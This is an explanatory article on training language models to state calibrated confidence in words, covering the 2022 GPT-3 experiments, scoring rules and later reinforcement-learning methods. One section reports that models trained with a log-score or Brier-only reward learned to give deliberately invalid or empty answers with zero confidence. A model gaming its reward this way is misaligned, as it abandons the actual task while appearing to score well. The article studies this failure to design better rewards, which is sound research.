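# Verbalized probability: training language models to state calibrated confidence in words

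## What does it mean for a language model to state a calibrated probability?

Verbalized probability is a language model's own statement, in ordinary text, of how likely its answer is to be correct, such as "Confidence: 61%" written below the answer. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2022) introduced the term in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to add such statements to its answers to arithmetic questions. They wanted the model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct.

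Language models produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, so a user cannot tell them apart. With a calibrated confidence, the user would know how far to trust each statement. Lin and colleagues thought this important for the models of the time, which often made things up, and also for any model that makes statements nobody can yet check, such as economic forecasts or answers to open problems in science and mathematics. They also saw it as part of making models honest. In an example from their slides on the work, someone asks whether they would enjoy a trip to Norway in January, and the model replies that it is 75% confident they would.

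A stated probability helps only if it is roughly right. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of a model that states 95% certainty but is right half the time. The article argues that such a model is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because the user has no signal to seek a second opinion.

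### Why token probabilities are a poor measure of belief

Language models already compute probabilities, but these apply to strings of text, which is why one might train the models to state other probabilities in words. GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single symbols (Braun, 2022, *Verbal Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Numeric Values with GPT-3*). At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. (Lin and colleagues use "logit" more loosely, for the logarithm of the resulting probability.) Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer as a string of text.

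In some kinds of machine learning, a model's output probabilities can be read as its confidence in an answer. For example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit, and a high probability on "7" indicates confidence that the image shows a 7. In TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022), Hilton contrasted this with a language model, whose logits give only its confidence "that a claim will be stated in a particular way", not its confidence in the claim.

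The probability a model gives to one wording of a claim can be far lower than the probability that it asserts the claim at all. Suppose a model would assert a claim 90% of the time, split evenly over thirty wordings, so that each wording has a probability of 3%. Reading that 3% as the model's degree of belief would make the claim seem almost certainly false to the model. Questions with several right answers cause the same problem without any paraphrase. One of the test questions that Lin and colleagues used asks for any number smaller than 621, and GPT-3 answers 518. A model that picked at random from the 620 positive whole numbers below 621 would give 518 a probability of about 0.16%, even though any of those numbers would be correct.

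One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, did something close to this by translating each answer into another language and back to generate paraphrases, then adding up their probabilities. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this improved calibration, but it takes extra computation and fails when nobody can list all the correct answers. A complex claim has a vast number of possible paraphrases, and it is unclear exactly which wordings count.

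They wanted instead to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether a claim is true rather than about how to word it. When a person says that a vaccine will probably work, "probably" expresses uncertainty about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". Braun also distinguishes uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge from uncertainty that no knowledge could remove, such as how a fair coin will land. The second kind doesn't arise in arithmetic, because every question has a definite set of right answers.

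The paraphrase argument is strongest for long or open-ended answers. But when a question has one short numerical answer and the model gives it in a consistent format, there are few other ways to word the answer, so the token probability may be a decent guide to correctness.

### Three probabilities for one answer

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of getting a probability from GPT-3 and illustrated them with the question "What is 952 − 55?" GPT-3 correctly answers 897.

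The answer logit is the log-probability that GPT-3 gave to the tokens of "897", after normalization (a rescaling, commonly to allow for an answer's length). It needs no extra training, but it has the weakness just described because it measures how likely the model was to write that string.

To get the indirect logit, the experimenter gives the question and answer back to the model, followed by the prompt "True/false:", and records the log-probability of the token "True". This probability is about whether the answer is correct, so a model can give "True" a high probability for 518 even if it was unlikely to pick 518 itself. Lin and colleagues prepared GPT-3 for this by fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example was labeled with whether the answer was correct.

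With verbalized probability, the experimenter takes the model's confidence from the text it writes instead of from these internal figures. After answering "897", GPT-3 writes "Confidence: 61%", or in another version "Confidence: Medium". This method also works for questions with many right answers, and it also required fine-tuning. The model generates "61%" the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process guarantees that the number corresponds to a 61% chance of anything, so any correspondence has to come from training.

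A language model would not become calibrated by imitating people. GPT-3's training text contains many examples of humans saying how sure they are, but their strengths and weaknesses differ from GPT-3's. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they do on multiplication problems like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied a typical person's confidence, it would be underconfident on the quiz and far too confident on the multiplication.

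The indirect logit also concerns the truth of the answer, so the main advantage of stating confidence in words is that it works in more settings. Some systems have no usable token probabilities for their answers, for example because they use a search engine or another outside tool, but any system that produces language can state a confidence. Ordinary users can also ask for one with a question like "How sure are you about what you just said?" Language can also express more than the probability of a single token. In principle, a model could describe a spread of possible values for a quantity, though the 2022 experiments used only single probabilities.

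### Calibration and how to score it

The formal definition applies to all three. Let a model answer a question, and let p<sub>M</sub> be the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(correct | p<sub>M</sub> = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A language model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns probability p, the fraction that are correct is p. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single answer given with 70% confidence, whether right or wrong, doesn't show that 70% was the wrong number.

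Lin and colleagues used two scores. The mean squared error (MSE), which forecasters know as the Brier score, compares each probability with what happened:

MSE = average of (p<sub>M</sub> − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A lower MSE is better. Suppose GPT-3 correctly gives 3 as the remainder when 23 is divided by 4 and states "Medium" confidence, which counts as 50%. That answer scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The MSE is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true chance of being correct is q and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q and the first term is zero.

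The mean absolute deviation (MAD) tests calibration more directly. The experimenter sorts the answers by stated probability, divides them into K bins with equal numbers of answers, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

MAD = (1/K) × Σ |accuracy in bin i − average confidence in bin i|.

Two sets of confidence scores can have the same MAD but different MSEs. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives 80% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the MAD is 0. The MSE is 0.16 in the 80% group and 0.24 in the 40% group, or 0.20 overall. If the model had instead given 60% confidence to all ten answers, they would fall into a single bin with 60% accuracy. The MAD would still be 0, but the MSE would rise to 0.24.

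Both sets of statements are perfectly calibrated, but only one helps in deciding which answers to double-check. A model can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones if it always states its overall success rate. The MSE penalizes this because it combines calibration error with sharpness, the degree to which forecasts differ from their average. In the example, the two scores differ by 0.04, which is exactly the variance of the 80% and 40% statements around their mean of 60%.

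Later work mostly reports two other measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) resembles the MAD, except that its bins usually cover equal ranges of probability and each bin is weighted by the number of answers in it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

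| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | MAD | MSE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

AUROC has the opposite limitation because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model in the first row had stated 8% and 4% instead of 80% and 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its MAD would rise from 0 to 0.54.

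*REHEARSE* (2025) proposes a method for calibrating stated confidence and compares it with a rival called FaR, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The proposed method had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 and FaR had 0.089, a gap well inside the margin of error. Calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that FaR was clearly better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.656.

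### What came before, and what was new

Researchers had already tried to match a model's tone to its accuracy. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk, on TriviaQA questions. The chatbot answered about 5% of them correctly. It sounded confident in more than a quarter of its answers, but only about one in seven of those was correct.

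To fix this, they trained a separate predictor, the calibrator, to estimate the probability that an answer was right, using BlenderBot's internal activations. They also fine-tuned BlenderBot to reword a given answer at a requested level of confidence. The requested level was confident when the calibrator's estimate was above 0.375, and otherwise a hedge along the lines of "I'm not sure, but I think...". Based on human judges' ratings, the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

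That is a large gain, and it came mostly from expressing confidence less often. Of the 3,793 answers in the final test, judges rated 1,062 as confident for the original chatbot and 72 for the modified system, and most of those 72 were still wrong. The calibrator had an ECE of only 0.018, but because the chatbot nearly always fails at this task, a constant prediction of 5% would also have scored close to zero. Mielke and colleagues also found that a calibrator restricted to the question did almost as well as one that also used the answer, as did an unrelated language model with no access to BlenderBot's internals. Much of what the calibrator learned may therefore have been which kinds of question are hard for the chatbot.

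In the same year, the writer Gwern Branwen came closer to verbalized probability by prompting GPT-3 to put a confidence label on its answers to simple trivia questions. Branwen did not fine-tune the model. The prompt contained instructions and a few worked examples, and the test questions were of the same kind as the examples. Lin and colleagues credit Branwen with showing that GPT-3 could express uncertainty in words under those conditions.

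Lin and colleagues wrote in their preprint that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown a model that could "express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language". This is narrower than claiming the first model to state its confidence. "Calibrated" requires more than plausible labels, and the model must generate its own confidence, whereas Mielke and colleagues' BlenderBot took its level of confidence from a separate predictor. The preprint does not cite Mielke and colleagues, so readers had to draw this distinction themselves. The abstract published later in 2022 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* omits the claim but is otherwise the same.

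## How was GPT-3 trained to state its confidence, and did it hold up on new kinds of question?

To train and test GPT-3, Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks for which a program generates the questions and answers. The tasks range from addition and rounding to remainders, percentages and prime numbers. Most are divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format (1000 or 1,000), and addition alone has 24. The sub-tasks vary widely in difficulty for GPT-3. A test of calibration needs this variety, because if GPT-3 got every kind of question right equally often, it could be calibrated by stating the same confidence every time.

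| Group | Use | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | training | 7 | 109 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multi-answer | testing | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? |
| Multiply-divide | testing | 8 | 71 | What is the remainder when 515 is divided by 8? |

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did badly on most of the tasks. Its median accuracy on the Add-subtract sub-tasks was 21%, and it got almost nothing right on many of them. It did somewhat worse on Multiply-divide and much better on Multi-answer, where its median was 65%. Smaller models failed so often that they could have been reasonably calibrated by stating 0% confidence every time.

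To be calibrated on Multi-answer, GPT-3 has to state much higher confidence than it usually did in training, on questions that involve unfamiliar concepts and have more than one right answer. Multiply-divide also introduces new operations, but each question has only one right answer, as in training, and GPT-3's accuracy is only a little lower.

### A label for the kind of question

Lin and colleagues first drew 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task. GPT-3 answered them with no worked examples in the prompt, choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers kept these answers fixed because they wanted to improve GPT-3's stated confidence, not its arithmetic.

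Next they estimated GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task. They rounded it down to a whole percentage and used it as the label for every answer in that sub-task:

label for any answer in sub-task T = share of GPT-3's answers in T that are correct.

The training set had about 10,000 examples, each containing a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples to write the confidence when given the question and the answer.

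In one labeled example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to the nearest 100, giving 57,400, but the label is 19% because GPT-3 usually got that kind of rounding question wrong. In another, GPT-3 incorrectly answered 17 for 6 + 5 + 7, and the label is 36%. The training thus pushed GPT-3 to state more confidence in the wrong answer than in the correct one.

Each label is right on average across its sub-task, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is correct. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. They call the label a "proxy objective" in their slides.

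The proxy conflicts with the real goal whenever a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If GPT-3 gets half the questions in a sub-task right, every label is 50%. A model that always states 50% is then perfectly calibrated, with an MSE of 0.25. Stating 100% for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones would reduce the MSE to 0, but the training would penalize the model for departing from the labels.

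Lin and colleagues saw signs of this conflict. As training continued, GPT-3 fitted the labels more closely, but its MSE against the actual outcomes on the training questions leveled off or rose, so they stopped after about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the set. If the MSE did rise, further training on the labels was probably removing some information that the partly trained model had about individual answers.

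### Why not train on right and wrong directly?

Supervised fine-tuning makes a chosen text more likely to follow a given prompt, so the experimenter has to supply a stated confidence for each answer. The experimenter knows only whether a single answer was right or wrong, which would give targets of "100%" or "0%". A model trained on those targets would tend to write whichever was more probable, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would get "Confidence: 100%". Using GPT-3's accuracy on the sub-task as the target provides intermediate numbers.

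The indirect logit avoids this difficulty because the experimenter reads the probability of the token "True" instead of the text the model writes. Lin and colleagues could therefore use the same questions to train it on whether each answer was correct.

Lin and colleagues could also have used reinforcement learning to train verbalized probability. The model would write a confidence and receive a reward based on a proper scoring rule, and training would make the better-rewarded statements more likely. They considered this more principled and more flexible, but chose supervised learning because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface and because they thought it would be an interesting test of generalization. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) later used reinforcement learning.

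It turned out that reinforcement learning was not the only way to train on individual outcomes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did so with a different loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Before the model writes its confidence, it gives some probability q<sub>i</sub> to each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues calculate the Brier score that each percentage would earn, then average the scores using those probabilities as weights:

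loss = Σ q<sub>i</sub> (y − i/100)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Ordinary gradient-based training can reduce the loss because it depends on the model's probabilities rather than on one sampled statement. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Li and colleagues object to group labels like those used in 2022 because using them means assuming that all the questions in a group are equivalent.

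A smaller change is to shrink the group of answers that share a label. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sampled ten answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the label. With this method, an easy multiplication would no longer get a low label because it was grouped with hard ones, but a wrong answer would still share its label with right answers to the same question.

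### Confidence levels named John and Sam

In a second version of the experiment, GPT-3 stated its confidence with one of five words. Lin and colleagues scored each word as the midpoint of its fifth of the probability scale: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better. They therefore used the names throughout, although their illustrations show "Confidence: Medium".

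This makes the words version less like ordinary speech than it sounds. GPT-3 learned five labels, and a user would need to be told what each one stands for. The experiment provides no evidence that GPT-3 benefited from already knowing what "high" and "low" mean. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) also trained models with five levels and describe the choice of wording as arbitrary, but they used phrases such as "very high confidence" so that people could read them.

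GPT-3 may also have learned the percentages partly as separate labels rather than as points on a scale. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the fine-tuned model would state a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in training. A model that had fully learned the scale could also use the values between those it was trained on.

### Results on the two test groups

After training on Add-subtract, GPT-3 was much better calibrated on that group than on either test group. The table gives the test scores multiplied by 100, and lower scores are better. The constant guess is the single probability that would have scored best on the training questions.

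| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Verbalized words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, verbalized numbers did best on both measures by a wide margin, with words second. On Multiply-divide, verbalized numbers did worst on both measures. Their MSE was about the same as the constant guess's, but their MAD was more than twice as high. Words did better and beat the constant guess in MSE, but did worse than both logit methods.

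This pattern is surprising because Multiply-divide looks more like the training questions. It arises partly because the answer logit works better for questions with one short right answer. The answer logit was bound to be underconfident on much of Multi-answer, where many answers are right.

The indirect logit was also very underconfident on Multi-answer, though that explanation does not apply to it. It scored about the same as the constant guess in MSE and clearly worse in MAD. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting. They could stop the verbalized training when the MSE against actual outcomes stopped improving, but they did not have this check for the indirect logit. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training procedure as well as in how the model expresses its confidence.

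A stricter test is to compare GPT-3 with someone who already knows its average accuracy on the new questions. That average can be calculated from the published scores for a constant guess. If the average accuracy is a, a constant guess c has a MAD of |a − c| and an MSE of (a − c)² + a(1 − a). Solving these equations for a gives about 26% on Add-subtract, 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide.

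Always stating GPT-3's average accuracy on Multi-answer, 57%, would give an MSE of about 24.5. Verbalized numbers did better than this baseline, with an MSE of 22.0, but verbalized words did not, with 29.0. On Multiply-divide, where average accuracy was 18%, the same baseline would give an MSE of just under 15, and words did better than that but numbers did not.

The MAD also gives some idea of how far GPT-3 adjusted its confidence, because it can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. On Multi-answer, the numbers version had a MAD of 16.4 and an average accuracy of 57%, so its stated confidence must have averaged at least about 41%. The training labels averaged about 26%, so GPT-3 raised its confidence substantially for the easier questions.

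GPT-3 was underconfident on the new questions because they were easier for it and it did not raise its confidence enough. In an example from Lin and colleagues' slides, it gives 518 as a number smaller than 621 and states 45% confidence. The answer is correct, so the squared error is (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30. Earlier work on calibration mostly dealt with models that were overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

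Lin and colleagues conclude that verbalized probability generalizes reasonably well to both test groups. The Multi-answer scores support this, but the numbers version's Multiply-divide scores do not, because a fixed guess taken from the training data was better calibrated. The researchers point out that difficulty changes little between Add-subtract and Multiply-divide, which favors a fixed guess. That explains the fixed guess's low MAD but not why GPT-3's was so much higher. The numbers version probably did separate easier questions from harder ones to some extent, since its MSE matched the fixed guess's despite its worse calibration, but it gave them the wrong percentages.

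"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also describes the words and numbers versions as performing similarly. The two tended to struggle on the same sub-tasks, but their overall scores differ a good deal. Switching from numbers to words raised the calibration error (MAD) from 16.4 to 24.0 on Multi-answer and lowered it from 19.0 to 10.6 on Multiply-divide. These large differences make it hard to give a single answer to how well verbalized probability carried over to new kinds of question.

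### Training on the harder questions instead

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the groups switched, training on Multiply-divide and testing on the other two.

| Method | Add-subtract MSE | Add-subtract MAD | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Verbalized words | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Answer logit | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
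| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Constant guess | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |

On Multi-answer, verbalized numbers did far worse than before. They still beat both logit methods and the constant guess in MSE, though they beat the answer logit only narrowly. In MAD, they did worse than the answer logit and slightly worse than the constant guess. Words held up much better and had the best scores on both measures.

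Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the training labels. GPT-3 gets so few Multiply-divide questions right that labels above 50% rarely appear in training, but most Multi-answer tasks require them. This fits the suggestion that GPT-3 states only percentages it has seen in training. Its success in the first experiment therefore depended partly on a training set that happened to contain enough high labels.

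The results on Add-subtract are more encouraging, as both verbalized versions, numbers and words, beat the constant guess in MSE, and words had the lowest MAD of any method. Across the two experiments, words beat the constant guess in MSE on all four tests, and numbers beat it on three.

### Fifty examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues also tried to get calibrated confidence from GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. They put examples from the Add-subtract training set into the prompt, each with a question, an answer and a confidence label, followed by a test question. They drew new examples at random for every test question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to imitate the last example.

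Given only a few examples, GPT-3 was visibly uncalibrated on both test groups. It began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model, which was trained on more than 2,500. This quick improvement suggests that GPT-3 already had some relevant information, a possibility that Lin and colleagues tested separately.

However, Lin and colleagues measured confidence differently for the fine-tuned and prompted models. For the fine-tuned model, they used the confidence that GPT-3 wrote. For the prompted model, they averaged the values of the five most probable tokens, weighted by probability. If GPT-3 gave equal probability to 50% and 70%, this would count as 60%, even though it would never write that number. They concede that this is "less in the spirit of verbalized probabilities".

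Averaging makes little difference to the fine-tuned model's numerical confidence, lowering the MSE from 22.0 to 21.5 on Multi-answer and from 15.5 to 15.0 on Multiply-divide. But Lin and colleagues found that it makes a larger difference when a model has seen few examples, as the prompted model has. The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-3 can pick up the task from 50 examples, but weaker evidence that the confidence it would write after those examples is nearly as good as after fine-tuning.

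### Shifts that the experiments did not include

All the test questions were short arithmetic problems in the same format as the training questions. Lin and colleagues note that accuracy changed a lot between the groups of questions, while content and format changed little. They did not test other subjects, such as history or biology, or other tasks, such as chat, long answers or forecasting. They also left open whether a model could use its stated confidence to make decisions.

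Larger shifts away from the training questions could matter a great deal. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that in ten later models, trained confidence follows accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it follows how consistently the model gives the same answer. One of the 2022 authors guessed that fine-tuning on simple math questions would not help a model predict world events.

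## Does the training work on later models, and how far does it carry over?

Later models are far more accurate than GPT-3, but on average they are still overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give a probability with each answer. The models were versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama, and the researchers did not train them for calibration. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right.

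The nine-point gap depends on which questions the test includes. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and school reading questions, where their accuracy was much higher, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

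Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For a one-year margin, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

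Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than chat models, with an average calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, stated an average confidence of 80% when the true probability averaged 53%, and its confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question.

### Calibration in late 2026

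Researchers now routinely ask models to state their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, Scale AI uses each model's stated confidence to compute its calibration error, although the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. In evaluations from the second half of 2026, calibration varied widely by task. These evaluations don't establish whether developers had trained the models for calibration, so they describe current models but don't test any particular training method.

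Some of the best calibration results come from labeling texts for social science research. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026) reported a median ECE of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models in the comparison all had medians above 0.157. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) reported an ECE of 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna when they judged whether texts contained fabrications, and both models were overconfident. On one type of fabrication, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

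*Frontier models need only one text*, a November 2026 evaluation, asked models to identify the author of a text and say how sure they were.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on this task. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 86.6% of the time. The hard-easy effect would suggest overconfidence in every model, since the task was hard for all of them.

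A model can also be well calibrated on average but unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found in September that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers to research questions. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied somewhat more. In one condition, it was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it put in that top range, but on only 65% of the 20 it put between 80% and 89%. In August, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model stated about 99% confidence on nearly every factual question, and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

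Overconfidence was also severe on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It stated an average probability of 61.7% and succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. The selection probably contributed to the overconfidence, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor those the model has overestimated.

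### Rewarding honest confidence

Lin and colleagues had left reinforcement learning for later work. Damani and colleagues took it up with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

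Reasoning models are usually rewarded in training only for whether their answer is correct. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model is not penalized for sounding certain.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it scores 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

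With this reward, a model can't do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0%, even though that confidence would be perfectly accurate. A model that states the true probability p that its answer is right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². The average reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be right, and 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic score subtracts −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the squared error, a model that states the true probability earns on average

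p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 the expected reward is about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. A genuine attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success therefore earns less, on average, than a deliberate error. A larger reward for correct answers would shrink that range but not eliminate it, because at low enough probabilities the expected log penalty outweighs the expected reward. With a bounded scoring rule, a large enough reward for correct answers solves the problem, and for the Brier score a reward of 1 is enough.

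Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a toy experiment. They showed Qwen2.5-7B up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and asked it to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1. After training with the log score, it answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy and calibration error (ECE) were both 0. After training with the Brier score, it made valid predictions, of which 34.4% were correct, and its ECE was 0.02.

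They designed this task to make the model very unsure most of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the log score did not cause this collapse and did only slightly worse than the Brier score. The reward for correctness mattered more than the choice between the two scores. When they trained the model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy on factual questions also fell to 0.

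### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

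| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

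On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it roughly halved the base model's error, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning increased it. RLCR's remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large, an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The separate classifier, a second language model trained only to predict whether the first one's answers are right, came close to RLCR on this measure. RLCR had a clearer advantage in giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

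Averages over several datasets are necessary because results on a single one can mislead. The model that had only ordinary training nearly always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

The improvement came mostly from the reward and less from the written discussion of possible mistakes. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to discuss its doubts, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without discussing its doubts.

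The gain also depends on the starting model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 after ordinary training. That is much worse than the 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the other six datasets, at 0.17.

### Models rarely try low confidence

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) identified an obstacle to methods like RLCR. Before any calibration training, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics questions. Wrong answers clustered at the same high confidence values as right ones.

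This matters because reinforcement learning only rewards what the model actually tries. If the model never states 20%, it never finds out that 20% would have earned more. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward any confidence value i is

push toward i = (probability of stating i) × (expected reward for i − current average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 20% once. Stating 20% would score far better, but the push toward it is only about 0.006. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.14, or 25 times as strong.

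Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The training had lowered the model's confidence on average without making it vary much with difficulty, the same weakness Michael and colleagues found in models without such training.

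Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then receives a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the correctness of that particular answer:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are correct) + ½ × y.

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The targets still average 60% over all its answers to the question.

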